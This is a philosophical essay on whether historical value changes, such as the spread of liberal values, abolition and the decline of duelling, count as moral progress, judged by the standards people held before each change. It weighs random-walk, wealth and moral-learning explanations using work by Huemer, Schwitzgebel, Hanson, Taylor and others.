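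Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose printing improved free inquiry by 3 units and damaged religious unity by 2, and that people valued both before the press. Let w be the share of weight that a judge gives to inquiry, so that unity gets 1 − w. Her verdict is favourable if

3w > 2(1 − w), that is, if w > 0.4.

Someone in 1450 who gave inquiry a third of the weight would have called printing a loss, while a descendant who gives it two thirds calls it a gain. They disagree even though they accept the same facts and use the same two standards, both older than printing. A careful judge would therefore report the weight on inquiry at which the verdict changes, 0.4, and look for evidence of how people weighed the two standards before the change. If the verdict is the same across all the weights people used then, the later shift in weights doesn't matter.

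### The objection that every standard has a history

A critic may say that this only moves the problem back, because every check relies on standards that have a history of their own. Parents' concern for their children came from natural selection, and scholarly argument came from particular schools. If having a history disqualifies a standard, no standard can be used.

The critic wants a standard that is independent of history, but having a history is no particular reason to expect a standard to be wrong. Vavova compares two conversations. In one, a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat, fed with false experiences. In the other, the friend confesses to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat. The remark raises only a possibility, while the confession gives you a 50% chance of being deceived. Learning that a standard has a history is like hearing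 the remark, but learning that it came from the change we are using it to judge is closer to hearing the confession.

Some cases lie in between. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor behind a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Our belief in free inquiry may be one. We have some reason to distrust our enthusiasm for free inquiry when we use it to judge printing, but not enough to stop valuing it.

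The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared this predicament to that of sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever bringing it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Similarly, we can examine the values that printing shaped while relying on values it didn't, and examine those at another time. Van de Poel and Kudina have a related view of justification, in which values help connect a new judgement with earlier ones and with other people's. Neurath's comparison doesn't show which values are sound, however, and a thoroughly corrupted set of values may fit together very well. The four checks are a way of choosing which values to rely on while examining others.

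The history of the thermometer, which the philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is a more encouraging comparison because there the rebuilding clearly worked. People first judged temperature by feel. They trusted early instruments because these roughly agreed with what they felt, and then used the instruments to correct their feelings, as when the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one. They never had a perfect thermometer to check the others against, so in the nineteenth century Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air.

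For values, the comparison with thermometers fails in at least two ways. Thermometers agree because the same heat acts on all of them. Antirealists, who deny that any moral claims are true independently of what people think, will say that values have no equivalent of heat. Realists have a problem too, since Huemer acknowledges that moral properties seem to have no causal effect on the physical world. If so, the wrongness of cruelty can't cause people's opinions to agree. When opinions do agree, people may have had the same interests or copied one another, just as a hundred thermometers would agree if somebody had set them all by one faulty instrument.

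The other difference is that measuring a bath barely affects the thermometer, whereas people's idea of privacy shifted as they used it to judge Google Glass. Physicists also had melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures stayed nearly constant while instruments improved. Parents' wish for their children to live is about as close as values come to such a fixed point, but we can't use it to judge how much free inquiry is worth when a society loses its religious unity as a result.

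## Looking for direction in the historical record

We can find out whether values have moved in a lasting direction without first deciding which values are good. A historian can record when a society stopped admiring conquest, whether other societies did the same and whether any of them went back, and people who disagree about war could still agree on these facts. The historical record may therefore give us evidence that doesn't depend on our own values, at least about whether the changes were due to chance alone.

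### What chance and progress predict

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel outlines a way to test whether societies tend to improve or their values follow a random walk. Suppose the best position on racial equality is +0.8. If societies tend to improve, one that starts near +0.8 should stay close to it and return if it strays. One that starts at −0.6 should move toward it, perhaps through −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. Schwitzgebel calls positions that attract societies in this way "magnetic". If values follow a random walk, no position should be hard to leave, and trends should be short-lived and differ in direction between cultures. To run the test, researchers would have to survey the values of many cultures over centuries or millennia. They could check, for example, whether norms of sexual purity come and go, or whether societies that adopt democratic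 representation tend to keep it.

A commenter on the post objected that a random walk may have momentum, so that a value which has just moved one way is likely to move the same way again. This is plausible for moral opinion, since young people notice which side is gaining and each successful campaign trains people for the next. If a value repeats its last move with probability 0.9 in each generation, the probability of ten moves in a row in the same direction is 0.9⁹, or 39%, since the first move can go either way. About ten of the 26 values would then show an unbroken trend of about 250 years. In a plain random walk the probability is 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, and we would expect no such trends.

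Schwitzgebel answered that it might be better to compare cultures than to follow one. There is no reason to expect momentum in different societies to run in the same direction. If eight unconnected societies are all moving on some value, and momentum alone sets the direction, the chance that they are all moving the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. He also suggested estimating how long momentum usually lasts, as people do for stock prices. But the comparison needs unconnected societies, because eight that read the same books provide little more evidence than one, and few societies have been unconnected since European ships began to reach most coasts.

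Magnetic values also need careful interpretation. A value may be hard to leave because everyone who tries it likes it, or because the authorities punish anyone who questions it, as when a state keeps its religion stable by executing apostates.

### Choosing the issues and the centuries

Schwitzgebel had suggested a more manageable version in *Has Civilization Made Moral Progress?* (2012). Researchers would choose twelve moral issues that philosophers have discussed since ancient times, such as democracy against monarchy. They would score average opinion in each era on a scale where −1 and +1 mark the most extreme eras on record. He simulated what they might find under a random walk and under progress. In the random walk, each issue started at a random point and moved by a random amount between −0.3 and +0.3 in each period. For progress, he added a steady push of 0.1 per period towards a target.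 With the push, many more issues kept to one direction, and their extremes tended to come at the beginning and end of the record. In the random walks, he wrote, extremes were as likely in the middle as at the ends.

The position of the extremes is a poorer clue than this suggests. A long random walk reaches its highest point in the first or last tenth of its course about 41% of the time, and in the middle fifth only about 13% of the time, because a walk that has wandered far from its start is usually still far away when the record ends. A better clue is whether an issue that moved one way in the first half of the record kept moving that way in the second. By chance, about six of the twelve issues would. With Schwitzgebel's push of 0.1 and 20 periods, about eleven would. But that is a strong push, and with a push of 0.03 only about seven would, which is too close to six to distinguish from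 chance.

The result may also depend on where the record starts. Schwitzgebel guesses that opinion since the 1600s would look like progress, while a record going back to the ancient world would look more like a random walk. He says we should perhaps expect reasoned moral progress only after the printing press had spread philosophical ideas widely, which favours the shorter record. But industrialisation may have pushed opinion in one direction over the same centuries, regardless of the merits of the arguments. A record that begins after the press also can't show which way values were already moving, which is another reason to prefer the longer record when judging the effect of printing.

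### Huemer's argument from the spread of liberal values

Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that history already shows a direction and that moral truth best explains it. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes needless coercion and violence. These are his main examples:

| Issue | Earlier | Later |
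|---|---|---|
| Killing | 10–30% of deaths in societies without states were killings; Europe had about 35 murders a year per 100,000 people in 1300 | Europe has about 3 murders a year per 100,000 people |
| Torture | Investigators used it openly, for example on suspected witches | Illegal in Europe and most of the world, after four centuries of abolition |
| Slavery | Many societies accepted it, and Aristotle defended war to capture slaves | Illegal in every country, after two centuries of abolition |
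| Women's suffrage | Even democracies barred women from voting | Countries began to change this around 1920 |
| Democracy | No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800 | About half of all countries are democracies |

From this evidence he argues as follows.

1. On many issues, attitudes in nearly all societies have moved in a liberal direction.
2. The changes fit a single coherent outlook and have kept the same direction for centuries, so they don't look like a random walk.
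3. Biological evolution is too slow to explain them. Open racism was respectable in the United States until the 1960s, and racists did not then start having fewer children than other people.
4. Separate cultural explanations would require a coincidence. Perhaps industry made slavery unprofitable, but then something else must have won women the vote at about the same time, and something else again must have made war seem less glorious.
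5. If there are moral truths that people can partly grasp, societies should slowly converge on them, as they have on the age of the Earth.
6. So the best explanation of the spread of liberalism is that liberalism is true, or close to it.

Huemer also describes how this could happen. Most people get their values from their culture and can't move far from it, but a few are slightly less biased than their neighbours. They see part of an error and argue against it. Because they tend to be reflective and influential, they often win the argument, and the next generation starts from the improved view. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but refused to extend it to atheists. Once his readers had accepted toleration for believers, others could extend it to atheists.

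Huemer grants that moral properties have no physical effects, so he explains the abolition of slavery indirectly. He argues that abolition was predictable because slavery is seriously unjust, moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust. His opponents dispute that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, so he needs the historical argument to support that premise.

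That argument depends on a fair choice of examples. Huemer finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, gives several. In Herodotus, a messenger meets the god Pan, who complains that the city neglects him, and the city's legislators remedy the neglect. Medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them. The essay also mentions graves, estates, prisoners and fetuses, and notes that the standing of abortion and infanticide has shifted back and forth.

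An atheist will reply that people stopped honouring Pan because they stopped believing in him, which is a change in factual belief. This is a good reply about Pan, but it doesn't explain changed attitudes to graves, since people still believe graves exist. Schwitzgebel's 2012 plan handles the problem better than Huemer's list because it would include issues that mattered to people in some past era even if they hardly matter now.

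Some of the evidence is also about conduct rather than values. Cofnas points out that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, though nobody thinks that Americans came to disapprove of murder more strongly. He makes the same point about the distant past, citing a study in which 13.4% of hunter-gatherer skeletons from the Americas showed signs of violent injury, against 2.7% of Inca, Aztec and Maya skeletons. The empires were probably less violent because they were better at keeping the peace, not because they had discovered that murder is wrong. Even without the murder rates, Huemer's evidence on slavery, torture, suffrage and the glory of war is enough to show a real trend over the last few centuries.

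### Would people who were learning move in a steady direction?

In *Testing Moral Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that rational learning would not produce such a trend. Suppose a woman thinks it 60% likely that some practice is wrong. She is about to hear an argument that will leave her at either 80% or 40%. She must regard the two outcomes as equally likely, because the average of her possible future estimates has to equal her present one. If she expected to end up at 80%, she would already have reason to be more confident than 60%. In general, if E(t) is an estimate based on everything known at time t, then

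expected value of E(t+1), given what is known at t = E(t)

A rational person's estimate may change a lot, but she can't predict in which direction. By the same reasoning, someone in 1900 who had watched a century of liberalisation and expected another should have adopted the values of 2000 at once. *The Narrowing Circle* raises a similar puzzle about people who urge us to get ahead of moral progress: if we know which changes would be progress, why haven't we made them already?

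Hanson's objection applies to what learners can predict about themselves. But if the practice is wrong, the woman's confidence that it is wrong will rise on average as she hears more evidence. An onlooker who knows the answer can predict this rise, and a historian looking back may see a fairly steady trend. A trend like this therefore doesn't show that people were irrational. It would still be odd for ideal reasoners to start out wrong in the same direction about war, torture, slavery and women's votes, unless all of these depended on one underlying question, such as whether people are moral equals.

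Huemer doesn't think people are ideal reasoners, and his account of slow social learning escapes the objection. Suppose conformity lets each generation close only a tenth of the gap between its parents' values and the truth. After ten generations, 0.9¹⁰ of the gap, or 35%, is left, and values have moved in the same direction throughout. An observer could have predicted this, but few people would have adopted the later values early, because that meant breaking with everyone they knew.

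However, the calculation comes out the same if we replace "the truth" with "whatever values suit a rich society". Once conformity explains why the trend is steady, its steadiness gives us no reason to favour learning over any other constant pressure as the cause. The pace is also a problem, because change in this model slows as the gap closes, whereas Huemer says liberalisation has accelerated over the last two centuries. Hanson says anyone who attributes the faster change to learning must show that people recently had more relevant experience or did more thinking. Printing and mass schooling are obvious candidates, but they would also have helped mistaken values spread.

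### Wealth, self-interest and imitation

Something other than chance or moral truth could explain an apparent direction in history. Schwitzgebel's post credits the philosopher Francois Kammerer with the suggestion that capitalism might dominate its rivals, which would give history a direction, though not a moral one.

Hanson thinks wealth accounts for most of what Huemer wants to explain. He reports that national values differ mainly along two dimensions, one of which closely tracks average income. Richer nations score higher on it, nations score higher as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in values. Huemer had already objected that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure, yet they did the oppressing. Hanson replies that a pattern between societies need not hold between people within one. For example, rich countries spend a larger share of their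 income on medicine than poor countries do, but within a country, rich people spend a smaller share than poorer people.

He summarises the research without naming any studies. He argues that wealth causes the values, rather than the reverse, mostly by analogy with roads and television sets, which are more a result of wealth than a cause of it. He also doesn't settle why wealth should favour liberal values in particular. He suggests that farming people lived by fear and that prosperity lets their descendants return to the values of foragers, but he doesn't insist on this.

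Cofnas also begins with foragers. In every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed, adult men refuse to take orders from one another, and the group shares the meat of large animals. He infers that for most of human existence people were fairly egalitarian within their own groups, though often merciless to outsiders. Farming then made large populations possible. These populations needed hierarchies, and hierarchical societies destroyed or absorbed the foragers around them. If so, the liberal trend is partly a return to an earlier egalitarianism, and whether history has a single direction depends on whether the record begins five thousand or fifty thousand years ago.

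Cofnas thinks two processes drove the return. First, most people dislike being abused and resist when they can, and one group's success encourages the next. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the new state constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Second, as societies grew richer and better policed, people saw less violence and found it harder to bear, and their greater safety left more room for empathy. Public burnings gave way to public hangings, then to private ones, and many countries later abolished the death penalty.

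He thinks neither process tracks moral truth. People defend their interests whatever the moral facts are, and empathy evolved because it led our ancestors to help their relatives and people who would help them in return. He concludes that we should expect convergence on liberal values whether or not objective moral truths exist, so the convergence by itself supports neither view.

His account fits the limits of the trend well. People have extended equality much further to fellow citizens than to foreigners, as we would expect if citizens had to win it by pressing their demands. He cites a 2017 survey in which 57% of likely American voters said their government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% said it spent too little. The growth in concern for animals fits less well. Animals can't campaign, so he has to explain it by empathy alone.

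Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, rejects the assumption behind both explanations that each society changed separately. The campaigns against slavery and against racism overlapped, and movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's language of rights. Countries copied and pressured one another, and in 1948 they negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations. They also went through the same wars and industrial revolutions, and similar conditions often create problems with similar solutions. Since people tend to conform to those around them, Hopster would be surprised if centuries of global trade had not brought values closer together.

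This is a serious problem for Huemer's claim that separate explanations would need a coincidence, and for any test that counts societies as independent cases. Hopster admits that mutual influence is better at explaining why values moved together than why they moved in the direction they did. He explains the direction by the lessons of Nazi rule and by people's wish to be consistent, since those who claim rights for themselves find it awkward to deny them to others. But he grants that a demand for consistency can also make people less inclusive. Part of the direction may be luck, and Cofnas reads Hopster as saying that the global culture is liberal to some extent by accident.

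Hopster's best case against Huemer is the history of slavery. If injustices end because people recognise them, slavery should have declined once people had good arguments against it, and those arguments were old by the nineteenth century. Hopster cites work by Nigel Pleasants, who found that abolitionists succeeded only after wage labour had become a workable alternative. Huemer could reply that the alternative merely removed people's excuse for ignoring a wrong they already half recognised. The dates alone don't refute that reply, but they do show that moral insight was not enough to end slavery.

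### Does a natural explanation leave room for moral truth?

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts that Cofnas has undermined Huemer's argument if moral truths don't depend on what people want. But some realists, in a tradition going back to Hobbes, hold that moral truths are truths about how people can best achieve their ends in the long run. Such truths depend on people's aims, though not on their moral opinions. If that view is right, people could discover moral truths by pursuing their own interests. Oppressed people gain by ending their oppression, and because they tend to revolt, their rulers have a long-run interest in giving way. Arvan adds that such theories predict how convergence should happen, so researchers can check them against history.

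Arvan concedes that some kings and slaveholders benefited from illiberal arrangements throughout their lives. The long run can also take thousands of years, since on Cofnas's own account self-interest and superior numbers favoured hierarchy for that long after farming began. The history might confirm that people follow their interests when they have the power to. But to call the result moral progress, we would still need a reason to think that following their interests leads people to what is right, and the trend can't provide one.

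Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, goes further than Cofnas and argues against Huemer's non-naturalist realism itself, the view that moral facts don't depend on our minds, have no causal effects and are known through rational intuition. Leffler starts from the premise that our moral attitudes are shaped in large part by upbringing, group loyalty and other influences with no reliable link to such facts. If the influences are unconnected with the facts, our attitudes are almost certainly mistaken. Anyone who claims there is a connection has to explain it, and explanations that appeal to intuitions of causally inert facts are less simple and harder to test than those social scientists ordinarily use. Either way, we would not know the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in. Leffler adds that non-naturalism is false if nobody has moral knowledge, a premise most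 non-naturalists accept.

A non-naturalist could give up that last premise, but she would then have to admit that she doesn't know slavery is wrong. More important here, Leffler assumes that some moral progress has occurred and asks which theory explains it best. The argument doesn't rule out other views on which moral claims can be true, including some that base moral truth on human attitudes. So although it weakens Huemer's explanation, it doesn't help answer someone who doubts that there was any progress to explain.

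### Direction and convergence in opinion surveys

Polls cover much less time than Schwitzgebel wanted, but they measure opinion directly. Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2019), in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*, used 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues. Their model assumes that arguments about harm and fairness move both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity move mainly conservatives. It predicts that positions better supported by harm and fairness arguments will gain ground in both groups, and that the best supported will gain fastest. The polls matched these predictions, and opinion on gay rights was among the fastest to change.

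This is good evidence against a plain random walk, because a feature of the arguments for each position predicted which way opinion would go. It also suggests why the changes fit together as Huemer says they do. But in the model, arguments about harm and fairness win because they persuade nearly everyone, and they would win whether or not harm and fairness are what matters most. The study also covers only one country over less than two generations, so it doesn't show whether the same arguments win elsewhere or whether the trend will last.

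Huemer's claim that values converge has less support. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved apart. Values about tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Values grew more alike within regions. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, as Hanson would expect.

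Countries' values can grow further apart even as they all change in the same direction. If acceptance of divorce rises from 4 to 8 on a ten-point scale in one country and from 2 to 3 in another, both have liberalised, but the gap between them has grown from 2 points to 5. Hanson drew this distinction in objecting to Huemer, saying that we have seen change but not obviously convergence. Forty years is a short time for a theory about centuries, so Huemer can say that the slower countries will catch up, but he can't use their agreement as evidence until they do.

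### From a trend to a verdict

How strongly a trend supports an explanation depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lasting trend across many societies had a 5% chance of appearing if values followed a random walk, and a 60% chance either if people were slowly learning moral truths or if wealth was changing their values for reasons unrelated to truth. Finding the trend would multiply the odds of moral learning relative to a random walk by 12, but it would not change the odds of moral learning relative to the wealth explanation.

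Other evidence might help show whether liberal values spread because people grew richer, as Hanson suggests, or because they learned moral truths. If a rich country became poor for several generations and kept its liberal values, that would count against Hanson. Learned truths should survive a fall in income about as well as knowledge of the Earth's age does. But even if wealth were the whole cause, the new values might be better than the old ones. People who no longer fear hunger may think more clearly about strangers, or they may just find it easier to be generous.

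Readers of Schwitzgebel's *Has Civilization Made Moral Progress?* questioned whether a lasting trend shows progress. One imagined that the restriction of women's rights in Iran continued for two hundred years. A chart of opinion there would show a long movement in one direction and a value that had become hard to abandon, just as a chart of progress would. Schwitzgebel agreed that a lasting trend is at best a necessary condition of progress. To judge whether the Iranian trend was a decline, we would have to ask what the restrictions did to women and whether the women of an earlier generation would have accepted them.

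## Judging a change by standards held before it

We can ask of any value change whether the people who lived before it would have seen it as a gain, judging by standards they already held. We asked the same question about the restrictions in Iran.

The judgment of people living at the start of a change is more informative than that of their descendants. In the random-walk model, a judge with the first generation's values sees steady decline, because drift carries the population away from those values. So if people at the start of a change would have approved of it, drift is a poor explanation. Their disapproval is much less informative, since they would object both to drift and to many real improvements.

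If we ask whether earlier people would have endorsed a change, we need to limit how we persuade them, since almost any change would fail on their startled first reaction and pass after decades of persuasion. In a fair version, we can tell them facts they didn't have and point out conflicts among their existing beliefs, and then they judge for themselves.

### From a corrected mistake to a new value

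A change is easiest to judge by earlier standards when it corrects a factual mistake. Aristotle describes a law in the Greek city of Cyme under which a man accused of murder was guilty if his accuser produced enough witnesses from among the accuser's own relatives. The New York Review of Books, in a review of a book by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, describes Aristotle's general problem with old laws as how to value tradition and still call a particular law stupid. This law is easy to criticize because the Cymeans presumably wanted to punish only killers, and having many relatives doesn't make an accuser right. If they came to think such convictions wrong, they improved by a standard they already had.

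A change that removes an inconsistency is a little harder to judge. Suppose a town fines every baker who sells underweight loaves, except the mayor's cousin. The exemption clearly conflicts with the rule, but the town could end the conflict either by fining the cousin too or by letting all bakers cheat. So we also have to ask which commitment people would keep once they noticed the conflict. In this case, nearly everyone would keep the rule.

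People can also change how they understand a value they already hold. Michele Moody-Adams (1999) argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* that progress in moral belief consists of a deeper grasp of existing moral concepts. For example, English law long treated rape as a grave crime but exempted husbands. The jurist Matthew Hale argued, in a work published in 1736, that a wife gives her consent at the wedding and can't take it back. English judges abandoned the exemption in 1991. On Moody-Adams's view, we can say that people had come to understand consent better.

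One way to check that a "deeper" understanding isn't just one closer to ours is to ask whether it makes better sense of judgements people were already making. In Hale's time, church courts would let a wife live apart from a cruel husband, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she had agreed in advance to whatever he did. People also already knew that permission for one occasion doesn't cover every later one, for example that a guest invited to dinner on Sunday has no right to come back every night.

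Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), a philosophy blog, notes that Moody-Adams limits her own claim. She thinks progress is always local, so we can say that the world has become freer under a particular conception of freedom, but not that it has become better overall. A verdict based on earlier standards can likewise show only local progress.

A new concept doesn't always express a new value. American women began using the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, but a woman who had left a job in 1920 because her boss kept groping her would have understood it at once. The change in attitudes to mountains did involve a new value. Many English writers of the seventeenth century thought mountains ugly and useless, but two centuries later people crossed Europe to admire them, and some came to think that wild land was worth protecting for its own sake. A farmer of 1650 who valued land for the food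 it produced had made no mistake about mountains that we could point out to him. He would probably see the change as harmless but odd, or as a waste of good timber, and we can't tell from his reaction whether he was missing something.

### Moves that make sense in only one direction

Charles Taylor argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that we can sometimes show that a move from X to Y is a gain without proving that Y is correct. He thinks people despair of settling moral disputes because they demand a consideration that both sides must accept and that proves one side right, which is rarely available in deep disagreements. Taylor instead looks for a convincing account of the move from X to Y as a correction, and checks that nobody could give an equally convincing account of the move from Y back to X. He takes this asymmetry from MacIntyre's work on the history of science and describes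 three ways of showing it.

Sometimes a later view explains a difficulty that people who held the earlier one had already noticed. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing keeps moving unless something pushes it, so they struggled to say what pushes a cannonball after it leaves the cannon. Later physicists assumed that moving things keep moving unless something stops them. That assumption removed the puzzle and explained why the Aristotelians had been stuck on it.

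In other cases, people who hold X face no such puzzle, but Y succeeds at something they can't dismiss. Before Galileo, many scholars thought science should reveal people's proper place in a meaningful cosmos, and the new physics achieved little by that standard. Yet they also knew, as everyone does, that understanding a thing helps you do things with it. They expected such knowledge to remain minor and couldn't explain why it grew enormously.

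Taylor's third way of judging a change is to look at how a person changed their mind. His example is Pete, who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he vaguely feels that the eldest deserves more. Once he puts this belief into words, he can't accept it. We can call the change a gain because Pete made it by clearing up a confusion, and to go back he would have to lose sight of something he had noticed.

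Pete's testimony is weak evidence, because a recruit to a cult will also say that he used to be confused and now sees clearly. So we need evidence from before the change, such as whether Pete acted on the belief before anyone suggested it to him, and whether even then he would have been embarrassed to say it aloud.

Taylor applies the second kind of argument to the prolonged torture and public execution of a criminal in eighteenth-century France, which the historian Michel Foucault describes at the start of *Discipline and Punish*. People of that time already had a reason not to inflict pain, but they also thought that a crime damaged an order built into the universe and that punishment had to repair it, so a horrible crime called for a horrible punishment. When people stopped believing in such an order, their reason not to inflict pain remained, but the main thing that had outweighed it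 was gone. An old standard gained weight, but here we can examine the reason for the shift by asking whether people were right to give up the old picture of the universe. Taylor grants that the shift also had other causes, some possibly sinister.

He claims only that Y improves on X. Some Z may improve on both, and the argument gives no guidance to people who never held X. He also admits that some disputes between very different cultures may have no such resolution. He says we have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant in the life of the Aztecs.

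### When a tradition cannot explain its own failure

Taylor's first kind of argument can apply to a whole way of life. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre 2012, first published in 1977) begins with everyday shocks. For example, a man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly until they suddenly fire him. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis because the man has lost confidence in how he interprets other people, in addition to losing his job.

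According to Lutz's *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (2019), MacIntyre later set three requirements for resolving such a crisis. A person or a tradition must solve the problem that caused it, explain why the old beliefs were open to that failure, and fit both into a larger story. The man in the example must find out why his employers fired him, understand how he misread them for years, and connect both with the rest of what he knows about himself.

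A tradition may be unable to explain and overcome its failures with its own resources, while a rival can do it easily. The philosopher W. Matthews Grant explains that members of the failing tradition are then justified in going over to the rival, provided the rival isn't in a crisis of its own. They need no neutral standard, because they recognise that something has gone wrong by their old standards and use the rival's standards to explain and overcome it.

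Earlier standards are therefore enough to establish that the old way failed on its own terms, but not to justify accepting the rival's explanation, because people who accept it are already using some of the standards that the change brought in. The old way's failure is the better evidence, so we should look for complaints that members of the old tradition made before they had heard of the rival, and discount what they said after conversion, especially if the rival's supporters held power over them.

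A tradition can also get worse without anyone inside it noticing. Followers of Thomas Aquinas think Catholic thought declined after about 1300, when Duns Scotus and William of Ockham displaced him, although Lutz says its leading practitioners saw the changes as improvements. Lutz presents the decline as a Thomist reading of the history. A follower of Ockham would call the same changes progress, and without a failure that both sides recognised, neither account should persuade an outsider.

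### The abolition of slavery

Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, calls the end of chattel slavery in Britain and the United States the most commonly cited example of moral progress. People before abolition were wrong about some facts in ways that even defenders of slavery had reason to correct. For instance, British defenders of the slave trade called it a training ground for seamen, until the campaigner Thomas Clarkson collected crew records showing that sailors died in it at a very high rate.

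In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. They recalled how frightened people at sea were of Turkish ships, whose crews might sell them into slavery, and asked how Christians who bought Africans were any better. They also appealed to the rule that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. Their slaveholding neighbours already accepted these standards, 145 years before Britain passed the Slavery Abolition Act.

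Their neighbours could avoid this only by arguing for an exception. Taylor observes that even the Nazis did not openly reject the ban on killing. They claimed their victims were not fully human, were guilty of terrible crimes, or posed a mortal danger. Likewise, few defenders of slavery said that anyone may kidnap and sell anyone. They said Africans were incapable of freedom, or that the Bible had condemned them to serve. People can test claims about incapacity, and Taylor points out that arguments from unequal ability fail when people try equality.

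The reverse also happened. In the 1780s many American slaveholders, Thomas Jefferson among them, admitted that slavery was wrong. By 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun was calling it a positive good. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, said that Jefferson's generation had wrongly assumed the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. He compared the slow acceptance of this supposed truth to the reception of Galileo's ideas.

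Stephens and the Germantown settlers each claimed to correct an error, and they resolved the same contradiction between equality and slavery in opposite directions. But the settlers had to assume hardly anything that their neighbours denied, whereas Stephens relied on a false claim about racial inferiority. Without that claim, most people who accepted the rule about treating others as themselves would have no excuse for making an exception for slavery.

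The argument doesn't apply to everyone. A slaveholder who openly valued his own race above others, like the Mississippi secessionist whom Wei Dai cited against Armstrong, could reject equality and keep slavery without making a factual mistake, and by his standards abolition was a loss. But few people defended slavery on that basis alone.

Moody-Adams holds that better practices apply moral insights, but Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges the idea that the insight comes first. Hopster cites a history in which abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour was a workable alternative, which suggests that many people accepted the argument after it became easier to accept. This matters more for explaining abolition than for judging it by earlier standards, because the Germantown protest shows that the reasons were available long before they prevailed.

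### The decline of aristocratic honour

A European nobleman of 1700 thought that a gentleman should answer an insult by risking his life in a duel. By the mid-twentieth century, most Europeans of his rank thought duelling foolish or criminal. Could the nobleman have seen this change as a gain by his own standards?

A duellist could have accepted part of the case against duelling by standards he already held. Duelling conflicted with his religion, and many duellists knew it. In 1804 the American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote that his religious and moral principles were strongly opposed to duelling, but he still fought Aaron Burr, who killed him. A duel also did nothing to show who was in the right, because a liar could win by shooting well. In 1844, after an officer had killed his brother-in-law in a duel, the British army changed its rules to state that honourable men apologise when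 they have done wrong. We could call that a deeper understanding of honour, though it also suited an army that wanted the duels to stop.

Taylor thinks people can argue about honour in this way. His example is communities in which a family may feel bound to kill a woman who has "lost" her honour. No argument is possible as long as these communities treat honour as ultimate and see foreigners' ideas of it as depravity. Once they notice that other peoples define honour differently, and that it has to fit with their own religion or other aims, they can start to ask what true honour is.

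But the nobleman would have lost something too. He would think that a modern man who sued over an insult and took money for it had sold his good name. Some of the nobleman's outlook rested on false beliefs about noble blood, which we could correct. His conviction that a person should face death before disgrace, however, did not rest on false beliefs, and it was consistent with everything else he had to believe.

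Here the reverse change is just as easy to describe as a correction. If the police and courts of a modern country collapsed, its people might begin to avenge insults. They could say they had been naive to overlook how much their safety depended on a reputation for hitting back, and that they had forgotten what self-respect was. Their explanation would be as convincing as anything we could say to the nobleman about his readiness to die for his name.

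The end of duelling passes the test fairly well, at least for duellists who were also sincere Christians. The wider decline of honour doesn't clearly pass or fail. Albersmeier reports that philosophers disagree about whether we may speak of progress in one area of morality when it brings losses in another. We should list the losses either way. Taylor himself thinks universal respect for persons has almost certainly led to the loss of some goods that belonged to narrower ways of life.

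### Judges who have known both conditions

Neither the nobleman nor we have lived in both worlds. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the competent judges of two pleasures are people who know both, and that the better pleasure is the one all or nearly all of them clearly prefer. We could extend this test to values by asking people who lived under both the old and the new which they prefer.

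Taylor calls Mill's use of the idea incoherent, because preferring something doesn't show that it is worth preferring. Smokers have also lived both with and without cigarettes, and they choose to smoke, but Taylor says elsewhere in the essay that even an incurable addiction to smoking would not prove that anyone ought to smoke.

The philosopher L. A. Paul identifies a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines that you can become a vampire and that all your friends who have done it say they love it. You can't know what it is like until you try, and trying it will change what you care about. Your friends' enthusiasm may show that being a vampire is wonderful, or only that becoming one makes people like it. Living under new values may likewise change the standards people use to judge those values.

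We can partly correct for this if some people have moved in each direction. Let h be the amount by which getting used to a condition raises the share of people who prefer it, and let b be the share who would prefer Y without that effect. Then a share b + h of those who moved from X to Y will prefer Y, and a share b − h of those who moved from Y to X. In a hypothetical case where surveys found 90% and 70%, b would be 80% and h would be 10%. The method assumes that h is the same in both directions and that people didn't choose to move because of what they already liked. For changes that affected a whole society, hardly anybody may have moved back.

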